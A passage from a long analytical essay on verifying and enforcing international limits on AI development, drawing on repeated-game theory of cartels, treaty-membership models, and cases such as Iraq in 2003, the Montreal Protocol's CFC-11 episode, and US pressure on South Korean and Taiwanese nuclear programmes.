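Private evidence would cause trouble even if mistakes were rare. Suppose B wrongly concludes that A has cheated, and resumes AI development in response. C, D and E saw nothing wrong with A, so to them B looks like the cheater. If A, C, D and E each have an 83% chance of detecting B's new programme, at least one of them almost certainly will, and there is a 47% chance that all four will. Those that detect it may resume development themselves, and any state that missed B's programme will see this as unprovoked. B's error would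 then have set off a chain of retaliation that every state believes another state started, though B is mistaken.

Better sensors would make the original error less likely, but B would still have to guess what the others had seen. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) describes the same difficulty in cartels. Sales vary by chance, so a firm with a bad month may suspect a secret price cut while its partners suspect nothing.

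### Why anyone would report honestly

Governments could address this by telling each other what they have seen before they act. But a government can invent or conceal a sighting, and the others cannot check evidence it keeps secret.

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, use a small example to show how unverifiable reports may still keep players from cheating. The payoffs are the same as those of Wolitzky's two partners, who each get 2 if both cooperate. After each round, each player privately sees one of two signals, say red or blue. Each colour comes up half the time whatever the players do, so a player's own signal reveals nothing about the other's behaviour. Without communication, cooperation is impossible however patient the players are.

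The two signals together are informative, though. If both players cooperated, the signals differ with a probability of only 2ε. If either player defected, they differ half the time. So the players announce their colours after every round, and cooperate as long as all past announcements have matched. A defector doesn't know which colour the other player saw, so whatever it announces has a 50% chance of causing a mismatch, which ends cooperation. A cooperator who lies also raises the chance of a mismatch, from 2ε to a half or more. The average payoff is 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + 2δε), which is about 1.7 when ε is 1% and δ is 0.9. With ε at 1%, cooperation holds at any δ above about 0.52.

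Signals could behave like this if cooperating meant working to find something out. Two players who did the work would learn the same thing, while one who didn't would have to guess. Similarly, two governments that had both measured a data centre's power use would report similar figures. Comparing the figures would expose a government that skipped its share of the monitoring, but it would do less to expose one that was secretly training a model.

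Awaya and Krishna also reverse the example, so that signals match closely only when both players defect. A defector can then announce colours at random and look exactly like a cooperator, so communication achieves nothing. Communication helps only if cheating makes the players' reports match less closely. Extremely patient players may not need to communicate, since Takuo Sugaya proved in 2015 that they can cooperate without it under very general conditions, but governments are unlikely to be that patient.

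A third member makes honest reporting easier. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, points out that a player will not want to report a breach if the resulting sanction also hurts that player. With at least three players, the group may be able to detect cheating without hearing from everyone. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, explains a related method that also needs three players. When one player has to pay another, the amount depends only on what the remaining players report, so neither the payer nor the recipient can change it by lying.

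The system of fines described earlier breaks this rule, because the accusers share the money. The members could fix that by denying a share to any state that testifies. If B, C and D gave evidence against A, the fine would go to the remaining members.

But this only makes B, C and D indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so any other interest could lead them to lie. The United States, for example, would benefit if a false report closed a Chinese data centre, even if it received none of the fine. A neutral country would be a better witness, but the countries with the best intelligence on China's AI programme are probably its rivals.

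Compte found that delaying the reports can also help. If players save up their observations and release them together, the group can run one accurate test on a long period instead of many inaccurate ones. But Obara notes that a player may work out partway through the period that punishment has become unlikely, and start cheating. For AI, a simpler drawback of delay is that a forbidden training run might be finished before the governments shared their observations.

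### Cartels with accountants

Some cartels solved this problem with audits. The citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to check each member's sales reports, according to *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007).

The lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal feed additive, also relied on sales figures, because its members could not see one another's prices. Two members wanted to divide the world into exclusive territories, but the American company Archer Daniels Midland persuaded the others to adopt sales quotas. One of its executives told a meeting in 1994 that if he was sure of selling 67,000 tons by the end of the year, he didn't care what the others charged. The company sold 68,334 tons that year.

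The same approach would favour limits on chips or computing power over limits on what a model can do. Members could count chips and check each government's declarations against a chip manufacturer's sales records.

Even with audits, each firm was tempted to under-report its sales, because firms that oversold had to compensate the others. The lysine cartel's members acted as if the figures were accurate, but Harrington and Skrzypacz at first left open why firms would have reported honestly. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), they then derived conditions under which firms report their sales truthfully and pay each other based on those reports. They found that the resulting arrangement closely resembled the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels.

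An auditor that published only totals would be less useful. Competition law lets firms exchange aggregate figures through a third party, on the theory that collusion is difficult if nobody can identify the price-cutter. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) examines this reasoning. Governments might prefer to publish only a total for all members' AI computing because it would reveal fewer secrets, but members could not tell from the total who had cheated.

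### How much pooling helps

Suppose four intelligence services watch the same state. Each reduces its evidence to a score with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 if the state is complying and 1.5 if it is cheating. The gap of 1.5 is half the one assumed for inspectors in the running example, so each service's evidence is fairly weak. The table compares four ways of using the scores.

| Rule | False alarms | Breaches detected |
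|---|---|---|
| One service decides alone | 2% | 29% |
| Any of the four can accuse, each at a 2% error rate | 8% | 75% |
| At least two of the four must see a breach | 2% | 65% |
| The four average their scores | 2% | 83% |

Averaging works best because the average of four independent scores has half the random error of one score, which raises the separation between cheating and compliance from 1.5 standard deviations to 3. States that share their scores therefore make fewer false accusations and miss less cheating than states that act separately.

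The vote catches fewer breaches than the average, even though each service can use a looser standard (a 6% error rate) when a second must agree, because a vote treats a score just above the cut-off the same as one far above it. Governments that want to protect their sources would much rather share a conclusion than the evidence behind it. In this example, sharing only conclusions lets more than a third of breaches go undetected, twice as many as sharing the scores would.

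Pooling also depends on the services' errors being independent. If half the variance in each score comes from something all four services share, such as the same informant, and nobody notices, the combined false-alarm rate rises from 2% to about 10%. If the services notice and raise the cut-off to bring the rate back to 2%, they detect only 44% of breaches.

A dishonest member can do even more damage. If one service invents a score of 5 against an innocent state, the average has a 70% chance of crossing the cut-off. The group could protect itself by discarding the most incriminating score and convicting only if the other three were enough on their own. A single liar could then never raise the risk of a false conviction above 2%, but four honest services would catch just under half of breaches.

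### How international inspectors use national intelligence

After the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from them. The agency has no spies of its own, so it began to make more use of intelligence from its members. In 1993 its director, Hans Blix, showed its board American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. A 2011 agency report on Iran combined information from more than ten member states with the agency's own inspections and interviews. Iran called the most damaging documents forgeries, but the agency considered the evidence credible overall because it came from so many separate sources.

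Governments often withhold evidence of a breach. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that governments fear exposing how they got it, since a satellite photograph reveals how good the satellite is, and an intercepted call reveals that someone was listening. An international body can help if it can keep secrets. Carnegie and Carson found that after the IAEA improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more intelligence with it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

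They also warn that states with good intelligence gain influence over the agency, because those states choose what it sees. In an AI agreement, Washington could pass on everything it knew about Chinese data centres and nothing about those of an ally. The agency's findings might then be biased even if they were all true.

The test-ban organisation avoids most of this disagreement by running its own network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories and giving the data to every member. A government can compare the shared record with its own secret evidence, and no government has to take another's word for what the sensors recorded. This works because an underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, where stations can detect it. Equivalent sensors for AI would have to sit inside the data centres, because a training run produces no comparable signal abroad.

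Chemical weapons inspectors have turned one government's claim into a shared finding by repeating the test. In 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, Britain announced which nerve agent the attacker had used. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collected its own samples, had independent laboratories analyse them, and confirmed the British result. It did not say who was responsible. A similar procedure could show that a leaked AI model exceeded an agreed limit, but it might not show who trained the model.

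### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In Iraq, a shared body did its job, but a powerful state preferred its own evidence. In November 2002 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to send inspectors back to Iraq and asked governments to give them any information about banned weapons. Blix, by then head of a separate UN inspectorate, led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA looked for a nuclear programme.

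The United States already believed that Iraq was cheating. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted conversations to the Council, showed it satellite photographs, and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. On 7 March, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that the agency had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. He said that documents supposedly showing Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that aluminium tubes Washington had linked to uranium enrichment were probably for rockets. Blix said the same day that the remaining work would take months. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks later, without the Council's approval. American investigators then spent more than a year searching Iraq and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

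The case for mobile laboratories rested mainly on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made up his story. German intelligence handled him and passed his reports to the Americans, who were largely unable to question him themselves. Several governments believed the laboratories existed, but because they relied mainly on the same source, their agreement was little better evidence than his word alone. This is the shared-error problem from the pooling example.

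The forged Niger documents are a more encouraging case. Once the IAEA had them, its experts quickly saw that they were fakes. Planted evidence is much easier to expose when a government hands over the original than when it only announces a conclusion.

Iraq is only one case, and many people doubt that weapons were the United States' only reason for war. Still, the inspectors' public and largely correct findings did not stop a government that was convinced they were wrong. A shared AI monitor would likewise be unable to stop the United States or China from acting on its own conclusions. It might have more effect on other members, who could use its findings to decide whether to join in punishing a suspected cheater.

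### An agency for AI, or machines that both sides trust

The way members collect evidence about AI determines how much of it starts out private. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides ten methods into three groups. One group, national technical means such as satellites and spying, needs little or no access to the suspected country. Another needs that country's permission, and the third depends on rules about the chips themselves. A satellite photograph starts as one government's secret, but members can agree in advance to share an inspector's report or a chip's records with all members.

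An agency could collect such records. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records of chip use, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare these with chip inventories. If the two did not match, the secretariat could ask for access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. The agreement would provide warning without capping either country's AI development, so it would require less of both than a restraint agreement.

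Other designs rely less on a referee. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes that states install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a data centre that they have all inspected and trust with secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe how such a centre could work. Each operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done. The other side picks some entries and runs the same work again in the trusted centre to check that the results match. If enough entries match, too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Both sides see the same result at the same time, so the result is a public signal. But Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure trusted by both rivals "a tall order".

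Chinese and Western researchers have started to discuss these options together. Shih and colleagues describe three complementary kinds of verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also want the two sides to develop the tools in a way that both can trust, since each would suspect a device that only the other had built.

None of these designs would do much to find chips that a state never declared. That would still depend on satellites, informants and spies, so one government would hold the evidence and others might doubt it. Whistleblowers who went directly to an agency would help, and Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. An agency would still have to treat a defector's story with care, because Curveball, whose claims about Iraqi weapons were false, was also a defector.

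### Secrets, standards and votes

Governments may refuse any of this monitoring because it reveals too much. Daley notes that inspectors checking whether a training run stays below a limit may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. Inspectors could also learn from this information how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

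Cryptography offers a partial answer. According to an article in Lawfare, one side can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct without showing the data. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in China similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that a developer can prove to outsiders that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system of this kind that rival states could add to existing data centres, and asks engineers and diplomats to find mistakes in the proposal.

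These techniques would also make honesty matter less, because the other side could check a proof without trusting whoever sent it. But Daley warns that even a series of minimal reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, power data and hiring records. The inspected state would then restrict access. The other side would be less sure that the state was complying and would ask for more access, which would look even more like spying.

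Control over the monitoring body matters partly because someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, though neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable loophole as proof that nobody can verify it.

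Daley proposes testing the monitoring jointly, using agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave, before governments settle on their positions. An international group of experts did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests that states could start sooner by setting up an incomplete system now, with the legal powers and precedents they would need to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

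Deadlock depends heavily on the voting rule. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote to stop it. The test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, requires at least 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection. The chemical weapons rule makes it much harder for a suspect and its allies to block an inspection. However, no member has ever demanded one under that rule, so an easy procedure does not guarantee that governments will be willing to accuse each other.

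The OPCW also found a way around a veto. A joint team with the UN had been naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until Russia blocked the renewal of its mandate in the Security Council in 2017. The following year, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff name those responsible. A joint American and Chinese secretariat could not settle disputes by vote, because every disputed finding would split it one to one. Adding other members could break the tie if Washington and Beijing agreed beforehand to let smaller countries outvote them.

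## What research on treaties says about the number of parties

The models of cartels and alarms start with a given set of members. Political scientists and economists who study treaties have also asked whether states will join, and they disagree about whether a large membership hurts an agreement.

### Why more parties might make cooperation harder

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) gives reasons to expect cooperation to be harder in large groups. Large groups find it harder to identify a common interest and negotiate over it. In the summer of 1914, for example, several governments had to find a way out of the crisis, compared with two in the Cuban missile crisis. A large group is also more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, cannot tell cheating from compliance, or is too weak at home to respond to either. Each new member adds to this risk, as it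 does to the risk of a false alarm.

Oye's last reason is that members that respond to a cheat by cheating too hurt each other as well as the cheat. In the same collection, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane grouped this problem of collective punishment with those of attribution and free-riding under the name "sanctioning problems".

States can set up institutions that define cheating and organise the response, or they can shrink the group. Oye's example of such an institution is CoCom, through which Japan and NATO countries agreed on a list of goods not to sell to the Soviet Union, so that selling goods not on the list would not provoke retaliation. But CoCom could not safely shrink, because a single supplier outside it could have sold the Soviet Union the restricted technology. Smaller groups also give up some of the gains from cooperation and can provoke outsiders. In the 1930s, exclusive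 trading arrangements pushed Britain into making its own.

### Barrett's model of who signs

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains why some treaties attract nearly every country and others only a few. Suppose there are five countries. Each country that restrains itself gives up 4 units, and every country, including that one, gains 3. A country that restrains itself alone has a net loss of 1, but if all five do so, each has a net gain of 15 − 4 = 11.

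Barrett assumes that countries which sign a treaty always comply with it and jointly choose whatever is best for them as a group. Suppose each country that restrains itself loses 4 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. Two signatories would restrain themselves, because each gets 6 − 4 = 2. If either left, the other would stop restraining itself and both would get nothing, so both stay. A third country gets 6 by staying out and only 9 − 4 = 5 by joining, so the treaty stops at two members.

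If all five signed, any one of them could leave and get 12 instead of 11. The other four would still gain 8 each by continuing to restrain themselves, so they could not credibly threaten to stop if it left.

The number of signatories is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of restraint divided by the benefit. In the table, the benefit is always 3 and the cost varies.

| Cost of restraint | Countries that sign | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all five restrained |
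|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 7 | 3 | 24 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 13 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

All countries join a treaty only when full membership brings them little gain. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gives up 149 to get 150, a net gain of 1.

The five-member treaty holds because each country knows that the other four would stop restraining themselves if it left. When restraint reduces a country's payoff by 13, four countries restraining themselves without the fifth would each have a net loss of 1.

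Barrett reached a similar result with a repeated game in which the punishers, unlike Green and Porter's firms, can meet and call off the punishment. Suppose a cheater has to make amends by being the only country to show restraint for one period. With a cost of 4, the others get 3 each during the punishment. If they forgave the cheater immediately, each would get 2 in a group of two but 11 in a group of five. A group of two would therefore carry out the punishment, but a group of five would not.

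He concluded that free-riding by outsiders limits cooperation more than cheating by members does. A member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving, so a threat that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating, provided the others can see both. Leaving a treaty is public, but a state could sign an AI agreement and secretly train a forbidden model.

Barrett (1994) found that environmental treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises his prediction as treaties that either include many countries but require little of them, or require a lot but include few countries. It says the history of climate talks has confirmed this. But the result depends on the assumptions. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial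 Cooperation*, found that membership can be large and grow over time if signatories cooperate only partially.

Barrett's model also assumes that all countries are identical. Most real countries have no frontier AI programme to limit, so his pessimism applies to the few that would give up a lot by restraining themselves.

### Why more parties might help

Competing states may care more about how their gains compare with their rivals' than about the gains themselves. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that this concern with relative gains matters less as the number of states grows.

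Suppose a state cares only about its lead over its average rival, and two states make a deal worth 2 units to each. If they are the only two states, neither gets ahead and the deal is worthless to both. If there are ten states and the other eight gain nothing, each partner moves about 1.8 units ahead of its average rival.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem, and Snidal offered another proof that did not rely on them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that the result still rested on two inaccurate assumptions. Even if Snidal is right, the relevant number is the number of serious rivals. If the United States compares its gains only with China's, adding 188 other members does not reduce its concern.

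Pahre (1994), in *Multilateral Cooperation in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, challenged the consensus that cooperation is easier between two states than among many. He showed that one multilateral agreement may achieve what an equivalent series of bilateral agreements cannot. He illustrated the argument with the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe.

One way additional parties could help deter cheating is by joining in the punishment. Suppose a state gains 6 by cheating one partner, and each partner's cooperation is worth 2 a year to it. If only the victim retaliates, the discount factor δ must be at least 3/4 to deter cheating. If three partners all retaliate, the state loses 6 a year and δ need only be 1/2. But if the state can cheat all three at once and gain 18, the required δ rises back to 3/4. A secret training run is closer to cheating all three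 at once, because one run could put its owner ahead of every other state.

Wider punishment also requires states that were not cheated to learn who cheated. Maggi, in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, identifies this as a possible advantage of the World Trade Organization (WTO) over bilateral deals, because the WTO can verify violations and inform third parties, even though it cannot enforce agreements directly.

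Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue more generally that states can design institutions to suit the number of parties. They expect larger groups to rely more on central bodies. The International Coffee Organization, for example, combined importers' reports to track what exporters had shipped. A WTO member needs the organisation's authorisation before it retaliates, so other members are unlikely to mistake the retaliation for a new violation. A similar rule for AI limits would help prevent the chain of misunderstood retaliation that can start when states act on private evidence.

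They present these claims as conjectures for case studies to test, and they accept much of the case against large numbers. They note that the cooperation Pahre describes is vulnerable to bad information, and that without a central monitor, even a little uncertainty makes cooperation in a large group much more tenuous. They also expect large groups to revise their agreements less often, because renegotiation is harder. For instance, commodity agreements among about 40 countries changed less often than monetary agreements among the G7. Infrequent revision would be a serious handicap for a limit on AI, since better algorithms could make a fixed cap on computing power obsolete within a few years.

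### Breadth, depth and starting small

Reluctant states that join a treaty may insist on weaker rules for everyone. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) used this risk to explain why founders might start with the most committed states and admit others later. They used the European Union and twenty environmental treaties as evidence.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning of Downs and colleagues with eleven states, ordered by how much pollution each prefers. Suppose these preferences run from 1 unit to 11. If members choose one limit by majority vote, all eleven would settle on 6, while the five greenest would settle on 3, so starting with those five gives a stricter rule. If changing the rule takes a two-thirds majority, as in their model, later members will also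 find it harder to weaken.

A stricter rule does not necessarily reduce pollution more. If the limit is a ceiling, the five-member treaty reduces total pollution only from 66 to 63, because the worst polluters stay outside, while the eleven-member treaty reduces it to 51. Starting with a small treaty is worthwhile only if the other states eventually join.

Gilligan argues that the trade-off disappears if members can have different limits. In his example, without a treaty, four states would each pollute 1 unit and a fifth would pollute 2. A treaty among the first four reduces the total from 6 to about 3.5. Including the fifth state reduces it to about 2.2. That state cuts its own pollution by only a third, but the others cut more because they get something in return. The fifth state would rather stay out and benefit from the others' cuts, but it joins because Gilligan assumes that no treaty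 takes effect unless every invited state accepts.

AI limits could vary by state or be the same for all. States could accept different caps on their total computing power, as they accept different targets for emissions. But a ban on models above a dangerous level of ability would have to be the same for everyone, because an exception for one reluctant state would allow it to build the models the others had given up. Such a ban would still face a trade-off between how many states join and how much it requires of them.

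### How the Montreal Protocol became nearly universal

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). It now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. When it came into force in 1989, its parties were 29 states and the European Community, which together used 82% of the world's CFCs, according to Gilligan. The treaty required ratification by at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of consumption, so small users alone could not have brought it into force.

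The Montreal Protocol became stricter as more countries joined. The original agreement would have halved CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996, with a few exceptions, and developing countries to stop by 2010. Rich countries paid for a fund that helped developing countries with the cost. Consistent with Gilligan's argument, different schedules allowed reluctant countries to join without weakening the rules for others.

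Trade restrictions gave non-members another reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them, so countries that stayed out lost another market each time a new member joined. In Barrett's basic model, a large membership makes free-riding more attractive, and he credits the trade restrictions with reversing this.

The protocol was also an easier case than most. Barrett argues that the benefits of a CFC ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The difficulty was attracting poorer countries and preventing production from moving to non-members.

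Members of the Montreal Protocol that miss their targets go before a committee of ten parties. Any party can raise a concern about another, and a government can report itself. The committee can recommend help, a warning or the suspension of treaty rights. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Other members restricted its CFC exports and tied financial help to its progress, and Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000. The other members treated the breach as a problem to fix, and none resumed production in response.

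### How scientists traced the missing CFC-11

Russia had admitted its breach, but the next serious one was secret. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Manufacturers once used this chemical to make insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

Sunlight destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, while old foam and refrigerators leak small amounts into it. Scientists can therefore estimate total emissions from how fast the concentration falls. After 2012 it fell only about half as fast. Montzka's team calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. They thought old equipment was unlikely to explain the rise.

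This showed that a breach had probably occurred, but not where. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which suggested a northern source. When air reaching an observatory in Hawaii contained extra CFC-11, it also contained other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia.

In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby narrowed the search with frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations jumped when the wind had passed over certain areas. The team used weather models to trace the air back, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the jumps. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Monitoring stations covered too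 little of the world to locate the rest.

Air samples could not show which factories were responsible, or whether officials knew. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. China's government disputed that illegal production was widespread, but it stepped up inspections and prosecutions.

Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. The timing suggests that exposure and Chinese enforcement worked, though the measurements alone cannot prove it. Other members did not abandon their own limits or cut off trade with China.

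The protocol, which has 198 parties, survived a large breach by companies in one of its most powerful members. But scientists took about five years to publish evidence of the rise in emissions, and another year to locate the source of much of it. In the two-state AI game, a five-year delay would raise the lowest workable δ from 0.5 to about 0.87, even if detection were certain after the delay.

### Which monitoring assumptions hold for AI

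Barrett's treaty model assumes that members know who belongs and who complies. In an AI agreement, members would reliably know only who belongs. Barrett worries mainly about free-riding by outsiders, but the problem may be worse for AI, because a state could join, secretly break the limits, and still receive any chips or trade that membership brings.

The argument by Downs and colleagues works only if founders can tell committed states from reluctant ones. Koremenos and colleagues suggest that demanding entry conditions can help, since a state that plans to cheat has less reason to meet them. An AI agreement could require states to open their large data centres to inspectors before joining. This would deter some states that plan to cheat, but a state with a hidden site could open all its others and still get in.

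Multilateral punishment depends on members agreeing about who cheated. A central body could make such agreement realistic for declared data centres, but much less so for undeclared ones.

The protocol's success with CFC-11 depended on the gas drifting across borders and staying in the air for decades, which let scientists in other countries measure it without China's permission and check each other's results. It also depended on the harm building up slowly and the ozone layer still being able to recover once the emissions stopped. A forbidden AI training run offers neither advantage, and it could finish within months.

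## Grouping states into blocs

If an agreement is hard to police because it has too many parties, its members could try grouping themselves into blocs. Thirty states might form two blocs of fifteen, each of which negotiates, answers for breaches and punishes as one party. If this worked, the agreement would be about as easy to keep as one between two states.

### What makes a bloc one party

A bloc can act as one party only if its members share a position, so that outsiders can negotiate with the bloc once instead of with each member separately. It also needs a leader that can make a reluctant member comply. This could be a dominant state, like the United States in NATO, or a common institution backed by a court, like the European Commission. Finally, the bloc has to be liable for its members, so that outsiders can hold every member responsible for a breach by one.

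Few real groups meet all these conditions. The countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI share a position, but none can discipline the others. NATO has a dominant member, but nobody would punish Norway for what Turkey did. Governments would probably resist liability most, since each would be held responsible for what fourteen others do.

### Thirty states in two blocs

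In the running example, each compliant state has a 2% chance a year of setting off a false alarm. A bloc that is responsible for fifteen such states has a 26% chance of at least one. The chance across both blocs is 45%, the same as for thirty separate states. Grouping the states doesn't reduce the number of data centres to watch or improve the evidence about them.

Bloc liability also spreads the harm from mistakes. When members fined only the suspect, a compliant state paid a wrongful fine once every 50 years on average. In a liable bloc, it would share in a wrongful punishment about once every four years. Bloc liability would also deter cheating less, as other collective punishments do. A state that cheats would raise its bloc's risk of punishment by 61 percentage points, from 26% to 87%. A state that answers only for itself would raise its own risk by 81 points. To be deterred, a state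 in a liable bloc would have to lose about 3.3 units when punished, instead of 2.5.

Any benefit therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as having fewer parties judge each other on private evidence. If thirty states each judge the other 29 separately, they make 870 judgements a year, and at a 2% error rate at least one mistake is almost certain. If they form two blocs of fifteen, and each bloc pools its evidence and judges only the other bloc's members, there are 30 judgements a year and the chance of a mistake falls to 45%. Members would still suspect others in their own bloc, but the bloc's leader could deal with those suspicions privately.

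A leader might also clear up an alarm before it does damage. Suppose the leader of the suspect's bloc investigates each alarm, the other bloc accepts the leader's verdict, and any alarm the leader does not clear ends restraint for everyone. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the leader's honesty.

| Who clears alarms | Chance of collapse in a year if all comply | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
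|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45% | No δ is high enough |
| A leader that clears 80% of innocent members and 10% of guilty ones | 11% | 0.65 |
| A leader that clears 80% of members, innocent or guilty | 11% | 0.97 |

Inspectors from a neutral agency could do the same job as the honest leader. Unlike them, the leader has allies that may already let its officials in and depend on it enough to answer their questions. But the rival bloc sees only the leader's verdicts, so it cannot easily tell whether the leader is honest or protecting its allies.

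### How Washington stopped two nuclear programmes

The best evidence that a bloc's leader can correct a member comes from nuclear history. In the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 troops from South Korea, President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

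American officials worked out what the purchases were for. They pressed France and Canada, South Korea's main foreign suppliers, and threatened to hold up financing for a South Korean power reactor. They also warned Seoul that its whole relationship with the United States was at risk, while about 40,000 American troops were still helping to defend the country. South Korea cancelled the French plant in early 1976, though some weapons research continued for several years.

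The United States had to intervene at least twice to restrain Taiwan's nuclear program. In 1976 it got Taiwan to promise not to reprocess fuel, and the following year it demanded further restrictions. Taiwan secretly resumed work in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA, which brought him to the United States in January 1988. American officials then insisted that Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied its plutonium, and Taiwan complied.

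In both cases the leader had better information than outsiders and could easily apply pressure. It never had to withdraw its protection, because threatening to do so was enough. It also acted before rivals did, which mattered especially for Taiwan, since Beijing has listed a Taiwanese nuclear weapon among possible grounds for using force.

These successes depended on how much the two governments needed Washington. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred dependent states from starting nuclear programmes, while sanctions have mostly failed to stop existing ones. The states that started programmes anyway were mainly those with little to lose from sanctions. A bloc leader might therefore control a country that relies on it for chips and defence, but have much less influence over one that could get both elsewhere.

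The United States also had its own reasons to oppose a South Korean or Taiwanese bomb. It had the means to press Pakistan throughout, but for years it was more lenient because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. From 1985, American law allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so until 1989, despite mounting evidence about Pakistan's nuclear programme. In 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, President George H. W. Bush did not make the certification, and most aid stopped.

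### Euratom and Europe's climate targets

A common institution can discipline members without relying on one powerful state. Euratom, the European nuclear community that six countries founded in 1957, has its own inspectors, who check nuclear material at companies across its member states. If a company breaks the rules, the European Commission can withdraw its nuclear material or put the company under outside administration. In 1990, the Commission put a German fuel factory under administration for four months over a breach involving a uranium shipment.

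Outsiders still did not accept Euratom's word. While governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom's members would in effect be inspecting themselves. Under a 1973 compromise, Euratom carries out inspections and the IAEA verifies its findings, partly by taking its own measurements. In 1992 the two organisations agreed to share more of the work. So a regional body can save a global one some effort, but rivals will probably want their own check on it.

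The European Union has gone further on climate by accepting a shared target. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, fifteen EU countries promised to cut their combined emissions to an average of 8% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. They then divided the target among themselves. Germany had to cut its emissions by 21%, while Portugal could raise its by 27%. As long as the fifteen met the total, all complied. If they missed it, each country would be responsible for its own share, together with the EU.

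The fifteen cut their emissions by about 12%. Spain and Austria emitted more than their shares and bought credits from abroad to make up the difference. Even under this arrangement, other parties could single out one country. In 2008 the protocol's compliance committee found that Greece's system for recording emissions was inadequate and suspended it from international emissions trading for about seven months, while the other fourteen kept trading.

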